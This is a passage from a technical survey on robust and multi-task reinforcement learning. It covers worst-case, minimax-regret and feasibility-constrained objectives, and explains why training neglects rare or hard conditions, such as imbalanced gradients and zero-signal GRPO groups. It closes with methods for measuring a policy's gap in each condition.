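EPOpt ranks individual episodes rather than conditions. An episode can be among the worst because the floor was slippery or because the policy tried a bad action on an easy floor. In the speed example, each speed has a fixed return on each floor, so ranking the episodes for a given speed also ranks the floors. The two rankings can differ in a simulation with random sensor noise or random actions.

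### Training against an adversary

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, introduced by Pinto and colleagues in 2017, trains a second policy, the adversary, to make the first one fail. The adversary might push a walking robot when it is least stable. The robot's policy earns reward for walking, and the adversary earns the negative of that reward. The two policies train in alternation, so the disturbances keep changing as the robot learns to resist them. Later variants train against several adversaries.

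The designer limits what the adversary can do, such as how hard it can push, and this limit serves as the uncertainty set. An adversary that observes the robot's state can choose a different push in every state, so it has much the same freedom as nature in a rectangular set. The resulting policy may therefore guard against sequences of pushes that no real wind or crowd would produce, and may remain vulnerable to disturbances that the adversary could not create, such as sensor delays.

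Queeney and colleagues point out that methods of both kinds interfere with training. Varying the parameters requires a detailed simulator, and an adversary that pushes a real robot could damage it. Their method collects data in the normal environment. When it estimates the value of an action, it replaces the next state the robot reached with a worse one nearby, which the robot never has to experience.

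Under mild conditions, these replacements provably give the minimum in the robust Bellman equation for an uncertainty set containing all transition rules within a certain optimal transport cost of the normal one. This cost measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution of next states into the other. The method still chooses the worst transition separately for each state and action, so its uncertainty set is rectangular.

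### Conditions that no policy can solve

A worst-case objective can fail if the uncertainty set includes a condition in which the task is impossible. The speed example could have a third condition, in which a closed gate blocks the way and the robot gets −1 for hitting it at any speed. The robot could also stay where it is, for a return of 0 in all three conditions. Every policy that moves would then have a worst case of −1, so the worst-case objective would favor never moving.

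Minimax regret avoids this result because it compares each return with the best one achievable in the same condition. At the closed gate, the best possible return is 0, so moving loses only 1 point. Staying still loses 10 points on a dry floor and 6 on ice. Medium speed remains the best fixed choice, losing at most 2 points in any condition.

The comparison also removes differences in difficulty that don't depend on the policy. Suppose there were no gate and every speed earned 10 extra points on ice. The worst-case objective would then select fast instead of slow, even though slow would still be the best speed on ice. Minimax regret would still select medium, because the gap between each speed and the best one in each condition would not change.

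But minimax regret depends on the scale of the rewards. If all returns on dry floors were ten times as large, the largest gap would be 6 for fast, 20 for medium and 40 for slow. Fast would then be best by this objective, even though the robot would lose all 6 available points on ice. The designer must also estimate the best return in each condition, which usually means training another policy there. The PAIRED algorithm (Dennis et al., 2020) uses such estimates to generate environments with large gaps.

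Another solution is to exclude the impossible conditions. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, call a condition feasible if some policy can achieve a return of at least λ in it. Their method, FARR, maximizes the lowest return among the feasible conditions. The designer chooses λ but doesn't have to list the feasible conditions.

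FARR treats training as a game between a robot and an adversary that selects the conditions. The adversary receives a large penalty if it selects an infeasible condition, regardless of what the robot does. In one example, the adversary hides a bowl in the left, middle or right cabinet, the last of which is locked, and the robot loses points if it tries to fetch the bowl and fails. Under the ordinary worst-case objective, the adversary uses the locked cabinet and the robot never tries. With a penalty of 500 for the locked cabinet, the adversary uses the middle one, which is hard to reach but accessible, and the robot learns to always try.

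To solve larger games, Lanier and colleagues build up a collection of policies and a collection of conditions. In each round, they

1. compute the best random mixture for each player from its current collection;
2. train a new robot policy against the adversary's mixture;
3. add three randomly chosen conditions, and train a separate policy on each to estimate whether it is feasible.

The result is a mixture of policies, one of which the robot draws at the start of each episode.

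One experiment compared FARR with three other objectives in Lava World, a small grid surrounded by lava. An agent loses 1 point per step until it finds a hidden goal, and stepping into lava ends the episode with a loss of 15 points. The adversary can place the goal in the lava, where the agent can't reach it without losing 15 points. With λ = −10, only goals on solid ground are feasible.

Under the worst-case objective, the adversary always put the goal in the lava, and the agent learned to jump in immediately instead of wasting steps on a search. Domain randomization produced the same behavior because most of the possible goals were in the lava. With minimax regret, most of the training goals were on solid ground, but the agent's worst return on those goals was still lower than with FARR. Goals in the lava still had some influence on training because an agent that searches before jumping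 has higher regret on them than one that jumps immediately.

Lanier and colleagues also tested three simulated walking and hopping robots, with an adversary that controlled the distribution of horizontal forces on the body. They tried three values of λ for each robot. FARR reliably achieved a high worst return over the feasible conditions, while ordinary worst-case training failed because the forces were too strong for the robot to learn anything. Domain randomization and minimax regret worked well only for some robots and values of λ. The comparison favors FARR because it measures success by the quantity FARR maximizes.

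The threshold λ also determines which difficult conditions the policy may neglect. In the speed example with the gate, λ = 1 excludes only the gate, and FARR leads the robot to go slowly. Setting λ = 7 also excludes ice, because the best possible return there is 6. The robot then goes fast and gets 0 on ice. Checking whether each condition is feasible by training a policy for it takes a lot of computation when many parameters vary.

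### The price of robustness

*On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues, 2025) defines the price of robustness as the performance that a robust design loses in the nominal scenario, and credits the concept to Bertsimas and Sim. If a dry floor is the nominal condition, the price of robustness is 4 points for slow speed and 2 for medium.

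The performance loss from robustness depends on which decisions can be postponed. In a chemical plant, engineers must fix the size of the equipment in advance, but operators can adjust the temperature later. Schwientek and colleagues therefore calculate the loss after readjusting the operating conditions for the nominal scenario, so that it reflects only the decisions that cannot be changed. Likewise, a robot that can choose its speed after testing the floor loses less performance to robustness than one that must choose it beforehand.

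Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) measured the performance lost to robustness in two small problems in *Robust Markov Decision Process*. In one, an operator decides when to repair a deteriorating machine. In the other, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose for a patient who moves between five states of health and may die. They scaled the rewards so that the nominal policy, which is optimal for the estimated dynamics, scores 100 under those dynamics.

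They compared two kinds of uncertainty set. The s-rectangular set lets nature choose the transitions separately for each state. The factor set builds all transitions from a small number of shared probability distributions, or factors, and nature can alter each factor. The factors can represent common causes, such as a patient's genetics, that affect transitions from several states of health. With deviations of up to 0.09 in each probability, the scores were:

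| Problem and uncertainty set | Nominal policy, worst case | Robust policy, nominal dynamics | Robust policy, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, s-rectangular | 85.46 | 97.81 | 86.62 |
| Machine, factor | 90.04 | 100.00 | 90.04 |
| Patient, s-rectangular | 31.51 | 89.56 | 38.69 |
| Patient, factor | 35.63 | 92.92 | 36.56 |

For the machine, the s-rectangular policy scores 2.19 points lower than the nominal policy under the nominal dynamics and 1.16 points higher in the worst case. The robust policy for the factor set is identical to the nominal policy, so it produces neither a loss nor a gain.

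The patient's results are far more sensitive to errors in the estimates. Even with deviations of at most 0.05, the nominal policy's worst case in the s-rectangular set is 45.75, less than half its nominal score. This is probably because death is permanent, so a slightly higher risk in each period adds up. With deviations of up to 0.09, the s-rectangular policy loses 10.44 points of nominal score and gains 7.18 points in the worst case, while the factor policy loses 7.08 and gains only 0.93.

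Goyal and Grand-Clement also tested the policies on 10,000 random sets of dynamics near the estimates. For the machine, with independent deviations of up to 0.09, the nominal policy averaged 97.6 and the s-rectangular policy 95.8. Protecting against the worst combination of errors reduced performance under typical errors. For the patient, the s-rectangular policy averaged 64.9 and the factor policy 73.8.

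They conclude that factor sets are less conservative because they link the transitions from different states. But in later notes, Grand-Clément shows that if rewards depend only on the current state and action, as they do in both problems, a factor set gives every memoryless policy the same worst case as the (s, a)-rectangular set built from it. Letting nature choose separately for each state and action would therefore make no difference, so the better scores must come from differences in which deviations the two sets allow, not from the links between states.

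With this kind of factor set, linking states does not make the worst case milder, because the same choice of factors is worst in every state. Linking makes it milder only if dynamics that do harm in one state help in another, as the drone's wind does.

### When robustness is valuable and when it is cheap

Panaganti and Kalathil prove that ignoring uncertainty can be extremely costly. They construct a problem with just two possible transition rules, one of them nominal. For discount factors close enough to 1, the worst-case return of the nominal policy is lower than that of the robust policy by at least

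c / (1 − γ)

where c is a positive constant. Rewards in their problem are at most 1 per step, so no policy can return more than 1/(1 − γ). The nominal policy therefore loses a fixed share of the largest possible return, however far ahead the objective looks. The theorem establishes that such a problem exists, but not that such losses are common. It also compares policies without memory, which cannot correct their behavior after discovering which rule applies.

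In one experiment, a gambler bets on coin flips until she has $100 or nothing. A nominal policy and a robust policy were trained with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, then tested with coins that land heads less often. The nominal policy's success rate fell sharply as the probability of heads decreased, while the robust policy did consistently better.

*Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem in which robustness barely reduces performance. A controller must use noisy sensor readings to keep a linear system near its target at the lowest quadratic cost. The system's response to commands is known, but the exact distribution of the noise is not. The robust controller minimizes the expected cost under the worst noise distribution within a set distance of a nominal Gaussian.

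Taşkesen and colleagues prove that a controller whose commands are a linear function of its past readings is optimal. The worst-case noise is Gaussian, like the nominal noise, and has at least as much variance. Designers can therefore protect the controller against this noise by assuming noisier conditions and solving the ordinary control problem.

In tests on 10 random systems with two dimensions and two time steps, the robust controller had a much lower worst-case cost than the nominal one, especially when the uncertainty set was large. The robust controller's cost was hardly any higher under the nominal noise.

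The structure of the optimal controller helps explain this result. The controller estimates the system's state from its readings, then multiplies the estimate by a fixed matrix to obtain the command. The matrix depends on the system and the control objective but not on the noise, which affects only how much weight the controller gives to each reading. With perfect sensors and noise that averages zero, the same controller would be optimal for every noise distribution, so robustness would not require any loss of optimality.

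Uncertain dynamics can create a much sharper conflict. In Fujinami and colleagues' example, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1, the two systems need opposite commands, and no memoryless linear controller stabilizes both. The small performance loss in Taşkesen and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence about robots with unknown friction or payload.

### Excessive caution and the case for guarantees

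Critics of worst-case training object that it sacrifices everyday performance to protect against improbable or even impossible events. Goyal and Grand-Clement's results allow a rough estimate of how likely those events must be to justify the sacrifice. Suppose the patient's true dynamics are either the nominal ones or the worst ones for the nominal policy. The s-rectangular policy scores 10.44 points lower than the nominal policy in the first case and at least 7.18 points higher in the second. Its average is guaranteed to be higher if the second case has a probability above 59%, and the actual threshold could be lower. In the speed example, slow has a higher average than fast when the probability of ice is above 40%.

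A designer who knows the probabilities and cares only about the average has no reason to use a worst-case objective. But the average can hide a serious failure. When 10% of floors are icy, the fast robot has the best average but gets nothing on every icy floor. Lanier and colleagues argue that this is unacceptable in many uses where safety or regulation requires good performance even in conditions that contribute little to the average.

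A worst-case objective also provides a guarantee without requiring a probability for each condition. If uncertainty sets built from data contain the true dynamics 95% of the time, the robust policy has at least a 95% chance of achieving its calculated worst-case return or better, a result Grand-Clément includes as an exercise. A high average return provides no similar guarantee, because the policy may do badly under the true dynamics.

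A worst-case objective is easiest to justify when failure is irreversible and the uncertainty set contains only realistic conditions. It is much harder to justify when the set includes conditions that can't happen, such as a headwind in both directions, or that no policy could handle, such as a gate that no robot can pass. CVaR is a reasonable compromise if the probabilities are roughly known, because it gives harmful conditions more weight but still accounts for their rarity. Minimax regret suits a designer who doesn't know the probabilities and wants to limit the loss relative to a specialist, but the resulting policy may have a very low return in a condition where even the specialist does poorly.

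When a policy is trained for the worst case, a wider uncertainty set makes the guarantee more likely to apply to the real machine, but it can lower and never raise the guaranteed return. The guarantee covers only the kinds of uncertainty in the set, so a robot trained for the worst combination of friction and payload may still fall if its sensor readings arrive late.

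## How difficult and rare conditions are neglected during training

The objective determines which conditions the best single policy, π*, would give up performance in. Training may not find π*, and the policy it does find often falls short of π* mainly in conditions that are rare or hard to learn. Researchers have described at least six causes, and several can act at once.

### Rare conditions supply little data

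If the simulator draws a condition such as ice in 1% of episodes, a policy that needs a million episodes of practice on ice must train for 100 million episodes in total.

Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem with three sets of tasks in which frequencies follow Zipf's law: the k-th most common item appears with a probability proportional to 1/k^α. In one task, an agent in a simulated room with three objects is told to lift one of them and earns 1 point only if it lifts the right one. The objects are drawn from a set of 50 with α = 3, so the first object drawn is the most common one 83% of the time and one of the ten rarest less than once in 10,000 draws.

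With IMPALA, a common policy-gradient algorithm, the agent succeeded in at least 97% of episodes drawn from the training distribution. Its success rate was 65% when all 50 objects were equally likely, and 59% on the ten rarest. Lifting a random object would succeed a third of the time. The agent can see the objects and read the instruction, so one policy could succeed with all 50. Inadequate training therefore explains nearly all of the gap, which barely affects the training average because rare objects have little weight in it.

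Chan and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because an agent's own choices also skew its experience. They tested this on a simpler task, where the agent had to approach one of two objects. They also trained an ordinary classifier, with the same input networks, to answer "left" or "right". Both scored 100% on the training distribution. On the rarest objects, the agent scored 66% and the classifier 64%, where guessing gives 50%. The main problem therefore seems to be scarce data rather than anything specific to reinforcement learning.

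The loss was larger in a grid world with 20 maps, where the agent had to find a particular object and the rarest map appeared about once in 640 episodes. IMPALA succeeded 69% of the time when all maps and objects were equally likely, but 24% of the time with the rarest objects on the rarest maps. In *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments*, Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) trained IMPALA on a smaller version with 10 maps and 10 objects. It scored 88.3% on the training distribution, 41.1% with equal frequencies and 0% on the rarest cases. Those cases are only four combinations of map and object, so the agent had not learned any of the four routes.

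Rarity doesn't always predict failure. In Chan and colleagues' third set, which has 30 different tasks, IMPALA scored 32% of human performance on the six rarest tasks and 31% across all 30. Some of the rare tasks may have been easier.

### Hard tasks need more data than easy ones

Training on each task equally often doesn't guarantee equal progress. Suppose an easy task takes 1 million steps to learn and a hard one takes 9 million. After 10 million steps split equally, the policy has had five times the data it needed for the easy task and just over half of what it needed for the hard one. Giving 1 million steps to the easy task and 9 million to the hard one would have been enough for both.

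In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026) argue that earlier work overlooked this cause and mostly blamed conflicts between tasks. They trained one policy to control six simulated robots and compared several rules for dividing the training data among them. The choice of rule made little difference for four of the robots but affected how well the policy controlled the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid.

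Equal sampling gives each robot about 17% of the sampling probability. The policy learned to control the Ant only under a rule that gave the Ant 40% to 70% for the first 50 million steps, and it made no progress on the Ant with about 30% or less. For the Humanoid, 25% to 35% was enough, and the policy learned more slowly with 17% or less.

Another experiment used four small mazes with increasingly distant goals. Corrado and colleagues gave each maze its own network, so that learning one could not disturb another. Collecting more data on the mazes furthest from being solved still sped up learning, so tasks can progress unevenly even when they don't conflict. They also tried sampling tasks equally while giving the hard ones more weight in the objective. This was less efficient than collecting more data on the hard tasks, probably because a larger weight amplifies the information in an episode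 without adding any.

### Some tasks produce larger gradients

Each update follows the average of the tasks' gradients, so a task with a much larger gradient influences it more, even if every task supplies the same amount of data. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, measured this imbalance in three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers each prompt several times and training reinforces the answers that score above that prompt's average.

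One training mixture combined programming, mathematics, questions about financial reports and a number puzzle. The other combined three sets of mathematics problems, from basic arithmetic to difficult questions. Each task in a mixture was equally likely to be sampled. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared length of the gradient was up to 15 times as large for programming as for mathematics. In the second mixture, it was up to 33 times as large for arithmetic as for the other sets. The gradient for arithmetic was therefore up to about 5.7 times as long (√33), which in effect gave arithmetic a learning rate up to 5.7 times as high.

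This is hard to justify, because the tasks with larger gradients did not always have more to gain. Wu and colleagues measured the learning gain at each step as the average reward shortly after it minus the average shortly before. Programming had the largest gradients in its mixture but one of the lowest gains. Arithmetic kept the largest gradients in the second half of training, when it was improving least.

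Sampling tasks more often when their gradients were larger lowered average test accuracy in five of six comparisons with equal sampling, by 0.4 to 3.7 points, and raised it by 0.9 points in the other. Larger gradients tended to accompany larger gains within a single task but not across tasks. Neither the rewards nor the lengths of the prompts and answers explained the differences.

Larger gradients are therefore a poor guide to where training is most useful. It is less clear how much the imbalance hurts the other tasks, because Wu and colleagues leave methods for correcting it to future work.

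### When every attempt gets the same score

A hard prompt can also produce no gradient at all. For each prompt, GRPO generates G answers, scores them, and gives answer i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the answers are wrong, or all are right, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so no answer is reinforced or discouraged.

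If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, all G are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The probability of a mixed group, which contains both, is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Success rate p | Probability of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
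| 99% | 8% |

Very easy prompts also produce few mixed groups, but the policy has little left to learn from them. The loss of signal matters more on hard prompts, where the policy has the most to learn. Sampling 64 answers instead of eight raises the probability of a mixed group at p = 1% to 47%, but takes eight times as much computation.

Mixed groups also differ in how strongly they move the model. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, when answers are simply right or wrong, the update for a prompt equals

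(√(k(G − k)) / G) × (average direction for correct answers − average direction for wrong answers)

where k is the number of correct answers and each direction is the change that would make an answer more probable. With eight answers, the first factor is 0.50 for four correct answers and 0.33 for one. Averaged over all groups, including those without a signal, it is about 0.46 at p = 50% and 0.026 at p = 1%. If the directions differ equally in both cases, the easier prompt gets about 18 times as large an average update.

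In an extreme example from *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a language model with about a billion parameters answered only 0.08% of school mathematics questions correctly when its prompt contained no worked examples. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight attempts would be entirely wrong, and a run with 6,400 groups would include only about 40 mixed ones. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which 80% of groups would be mixed. Many of the original failures had little to do with arithmetic, since the model often gave no real answer.

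Prompts that give no training signal are common. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model given 32 attempts at each problem in a standard training set solved fewer than half of the problems even once. *EP-GRPO* (2026) cites earlier work in which the proportion of groups with no gradient varied drastically between tasks, so tasks sampled equally often may contribute very unequally to learning.

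Choosing prompts more carefully can't solve the problem completely. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that no sampling rule can create a gradient on a prompt with p = 0. Many robot tasks avoid this by scoring every step, so a walking robot that always falls can still receive more reward for falling later.

### Normalizing advantages across all tasks

Many algorithms rescale advantages before each update by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If they compute the mean and standard deviation across all tasks together, a task with low returns can receive misleading updates.

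Suppose two attempts at task A return 90 and 110, and two at task B return 2 and 8. If the algorithm normalizes these returns together, the four advantages are 0.78, 1.20, −1.05 and −0.93. Both attempts at B have negative advantages, so the update discourages the better one almost as strongly as the worse one. Normalizing each task separately gives advantages of −1 and 1 for both tasks.

A well-trained critic reduces this problem by subtracting each task's expected return before normalization. The advantages are then ±10 for task A and ±3 for task B. Pooled normalization no longer reverses any signs, but it scales the advantages to ±1.35 and ±0.41, so task A still has over three times as much influence as task B.

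Corrado and colleagues found that normalizing each task separately helped their policies learn more efficiently. *AgentRL* (2025), a system for training language models on several interactive tasks, also normalizes each task separately, because a model can otherwise learn tasks of different difficulty and length at very different rates.

*Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that this method equalizes the size of the gradients but ignores other differences in how the policy learns each task. The claim about gradient size is doubtful, because GRPO already normalizes rewards separately for each prompt, and Wu and colleagues still found very unequal gradients. Gradient sizes differed between their tasks even when the advantages were equally large, because the advantage is only one factor in the gradient.

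### Conflicting gradients

Two tasks' gradients conflict when they point in opposing directions, so that a change that helps one task harms the other. Suppose that a policy has two parameters and that the gradients are

g₁ = (4, 1) for task 1 and g₂ = (−2, 1) for task 2

The average of the two task gradients, (4, 1) and (−2, 1), is (1, 1). For a small step, the change in a task's return is proportional to the dot product of the step and the task's gradient. A step along (1, 1) changes the return on task 1 by 4 + 1 = 5 units and on task 2 by −2 + 1 = −1 unit. The average return rises, but task 2 gets worse. A step along (0, 1) would have raised the return on both tasks by 1 unit.

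Conflict is much more harmful when the gradients also differ in size. If two gradients are equally long, a small step along their average never lowers either task's return. If one is 5.7 times as long as the other, as in the most extreme case that Wu and colleagues measured, the step lowers the return of the task with the shorter gradient whenever the angle between them is more than about 100 degrees. With many tasks, several similar gradients can outweigh a single opposing one even if all are equally long.

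Gradients from different environments can conflict even when training succeeds. At the policy with the highest average return, the average gradient is normally zero, so any nonzero gradients from individual environments cancel out. This conflict reflects the compromise of using one policy for many environments. Conflict adds to the training shortfall only if it slows or stops training before the policy reaches that point. Gradient-editing methods try to prevent this by changing the direction of the update.

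Qu and colleagues observed a related kind of interference. They trained a language model on a hard problem, either alone or with an easy one. Adding an unrelated easy problem substantially slowed progress on the hard one, while adding a closely related, similarly easy problem slowed it less.

Qu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 256 hard problems, using models that had failed all 128 attempts at each. Adding 256 easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but progress then leveled off, and the model finally solved fewer of them than a model trained only on hard problems. They attribute this to "ray interference", a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving where it already earns reward instead of finding reward elsewhere. They infer this from the learning curves and don't report the angles between the gradients.

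### A randomized policy that favored slippery floors

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) reports a clear case of neglect in ordinary domain randomization. For three simulated robots (the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half Cheetah and the four-legged Ant), it compares policies trained with plain PPO on the standard robot, with domain randomization, and against one or more adversaries.

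Each adversary added commands to the robot's, up to a quarter of the robot's maximum command. In the versions with several adversaries, the simulator picked one at random for each episode. Vinitsky and colleagues then measured the average reward over a range of body masses and friction levels. The domain-randomized policy had trained on these same ranges, which should have given it an advantage.

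| Robot | Plain PPO | Domain randomization | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1182 | 2662 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 |
| Half Cheetah | 5659 | 3864 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 |
| Ant | 6336 | 6743 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 |

Domain randomization was best for Hopper and Ant but worst for Half Cheetah, where it scored 32% less than plain PPO. The Half Cheetah's friction ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 times the normal value. The randomized policy did much worse in the rest of this range than at the low end, which lowered its average.

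The average objective cannot by itself explain this result. Policies trained against five adversaries averaged 6323 over the same ranges, so the best possible average is at least that high. The randomized policies fell at least 2459 points short of the best possible average, and training accounts for this part of their gap. Vinitsky and colleagues also conclude that optimization difficulties were partly to blame.

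Changing the friction range to between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal made domain randomization the most robust method for Half Cheetah too. The new range fixed the training but also excluded the most slippery floors, so the experiment doesn't show how to train a randomized policy that works well over the whole original range.

Another weakness of training against a single adversary is that a robot can learn to handle only that adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot walking east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall when the wind stops or changes direction. In their simulations, robots trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other training runs. Robots trained against three adversaries were robust to adversaries from other runs.

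Adding adversaries didn't always help. In eight Hopper tests that gave different friction levels to different parts of the body and the floor, performance rose up to three adversaries and then generally declined, perhaps because each adversary had less training data. Policies trained against three adversaries averaged 1,598, almost the same as the 1,636 for domain randomization. But they scored about 600 on three of the tests and over 2,000 on the other five, while the domain-randomized policies scored between 1,560 and 1,710 on all eight.

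### Training only on hard problems

If easy problems crowd out hard ones, one possible solution is to remove the easy ones, which Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a point for a correct answer. Primacy bias is a network's tendency to rely too heavily on what it learned first, which for a language model means what it learned before reinforcement learning.

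Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 7,500 mathematics problems and discarded the problems it still never solved. They sorted the rest into difficulty levels by the trained model's success rate, then trained a separate copy of the original model on each level. Gradients were larger for the easier levels, so they argue that easy problems dominate the updates when training mixes them with hard ones.

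Yet training only on hard problems produced little improvement in accuracy, even on the training problems themselves. A second model, from the Llama family, also learned much more slowly from the hard problems than from the full set. So competition from easy problems can't be the whole explanation, and rare successes are probably part of it. Nguyen and colleagues used 16 answers per prompt, so a problem with a 1% success rate would produce a mixed group only 15% of the time.

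The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning barely changes the model's internal features, so it struggles with problems those features don't suit. A linear approximation around the original model predicted the outputs of several models trained with reinforcement learning almost perfectly, but failed for models trained to imitate worked solutions. To test the effect of earlier learning directly, they trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then switched to reinforcement learning. The more uneven the original data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

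Hard-only training looked better on another measure. Pass@128 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. After 512 training steps, the scores on three test sets were:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.77 | 53.91 | 94.31 |
| All | 67.87 | 48.83 | 93.24 |
| Hard only | 69.87 | 52.98 | 94.51 |
| Easy only | 66.38 | 49.18 | 92.47 |

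Training only on hard problems preserved the model's ability to find occasional solutions better than training on all problems. The Llama model showed the same pattern, although its hard-only version scored below the original on two of the three sets. These are single runs without error bars, so the small gains over the original model could be due to chance. The advantage over training on all problems is more convincing because it appeared on all three sets for both models.

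When Nguyen and colleagues extended training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, Pass@128 kept rising on problems that the original model had never solved. But the model began to forget easy problems, and its overall Pass@128 fell.

### Which kinds of neglect more training cures

More training can fix neglect that comes only from a lack of data. The policy eventually sees a rare condition often enough, and it eventually gets enough experience with a hard task if it doesn't forget what it has learned in the meantime. Chan and colleagues note that their agents might have continued to improve slowly with longer training. In Nguyen and colleagues' digit experiment, the network eventually got the rare training digits right.

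Progress may be invisible for a long time and then come suddenly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes language models that improved abruptly on hard programming problems after hundreds or thousands of training steps. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, using problems that differ in the number of reasoning steps they require. If that number increases gradually across the problems, skill on shorter problems carries over to slightly longer ones. If there is a large gap between the easy and hard problems, performance on the hard ones can plateau for a long time before it improves.

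The rarer successes are on a problem, the longer it takes to get a mixed group, meaning one with both successful and failed attempts. With groups of eight attempts, the first mixed group appears after an average of 13 groups if the success rate is 1%, and about 1,250 if it is 0.01%. If the success rate is zero, no mixed group appears unless training on other problems raises the rate. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined 190 problems on which a model had got either all or none of 512 answers right. When the model trained on these problems, the reward signal vanished, and the updates came mainly from a penalty for moving away from the original model.

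Other kinds of neglect can persist however long training lasts. Pooled normalization can keep discouraging the better actions in a low-return task as long as the critic doesn't correct for the difference between tasks. A policy trained against only one adversary may never practice against disturbances that adversary doesn't produce. Longer training also can't recover the performance lost when one policy has to compromise between environments.

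A flat learning curve can mean that a condition needs more training time or a different method. Training on that condition alone helps distinguish the two. If the policy then improves, the mixture was probably limiting its progress, as with the hard problems that Qu and colleagues trained on separately. If it still never succeeds, it may need help to reach its first success. Qu and colleagues helped by adding the opening of a human-written solution to some prompts. The model learned to finish those solutions and then solved more of the same problems without the hint.

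## Measuring the gap in each condition

Suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time in the conditions that make up 99% of its use, and never succeeds in the remaining 1%. Its average success rate is 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 0% = 94.05%, less than a point below that of a policy that succeeds 95% of the time everywhere. A test of 1,000 random episodes estimates the average only to within about 1.5 points, so it can't reliably tell the two apart. The failure becomes obvious only if the evaluator measures success in each condition separately.

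### From returns to gaps

The evaluator first divides the possible conditions into groups. For a walking robot, these could be ranges of friction and payload, and for a power grid, one group for each line that might fail. The number of groups grows quickly as more variables are included. Five ranges each for friction, payload and motor strength give 125 groups, or 12,500 episodes at 100 per group. Wider ranges need fewer episodes, but they can hide a failure in part of a range, just as the overall average does.

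Within each condition, every policy should face the same mix of starting positions. If the evaluator draws them at random, one policy may get more of the easy ones. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a study of how to compare robot policies, describes drawing starting positions without replacement so that every policy gets each type equally often.

Measuring the gap on ice requires a reference policy, which can be a specialist trained only on ice or an oracle. An oracle is a single policy that trains on all conditions and observes the true context, like Kumar and colleagues' Expert. It needs one training run, while specialists for 125 conditions need 125. But an oracle can learn rare conditions poorly, as any generalist can. It also adds nothing if the ordinary policy already observes the context, as a language model does.

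A specialist's return is an estimate of the best possible return, V*_c, and usually a low one because training is imperfect. If a specialist gets 80 where 100 is possible, a generalist that gets 78 appears to have a gap of 2 instead of 22. The measured gap is negative if the generalist beats the specialist, perhaps because it learned something useful in other conditions. A better estimate of V*_c is the highest return that any available policy achieves in the condition. The evaluator should then test that policy again on new episodes, because the highest of several noisy scores usually overstates the policy's true return.

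The measured gap also depends on the specialist's training budget. A specialist that trains for as many episodes as the generalist's entire run gets far more practice in its own condition than the generalist did. If it trains for only as many episodes as the generalist had in that condition, any remaining advantage can't come from extra data.

### Comparing gaps across conditions

Returns in different conditions often have different scales, so evaluators normalize the gaps. One common formula uses a simple baseline, such as a policy that acts at random:

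normalized gap = (V_specialist − V_policy) / (V_specialist − V_baseline)

The choice of formula can change which condition looks worst. In this made-up example, even random actions earn a return downhill, because the robot slides:

| Condition | Random actions | Policy | Specialist | Gap in points | Gap as share of specialist's return | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 0 | 90 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
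| Ice | 0 | 14 | 20 | 6 | 30% | 30% |
| Downhill | 50 | 56 | 60 | 4 | 7% | 40% |

The worst condition is different in each of the last three columns. The gap in points makes sense if a point is worth the same in every condition. The normalized gap suits returns with arbitrary scales, but it is unstable when the specialist barely beats the baseline. If the specialist's downhill return were 62 instead of 60, the normalized gap there would be 50%. Evaluators should choose the formula before they see the results, because otherwise they can choose which condition to call the worst.

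The results should include the gap in every condition, the largest gap, and the average over a tail, such as the worst 20% of conditions, all with confidence intervals. The largest observed gap tends to overstate the true largest gap. Suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time in each of 100 conditions, and the evaluator runs 50 episodes in each. There is about a 70% chance that the observed success rate will be 86% or lower in at least one condition. Retesting the apparent worst conditions with new episodes removes this bias.

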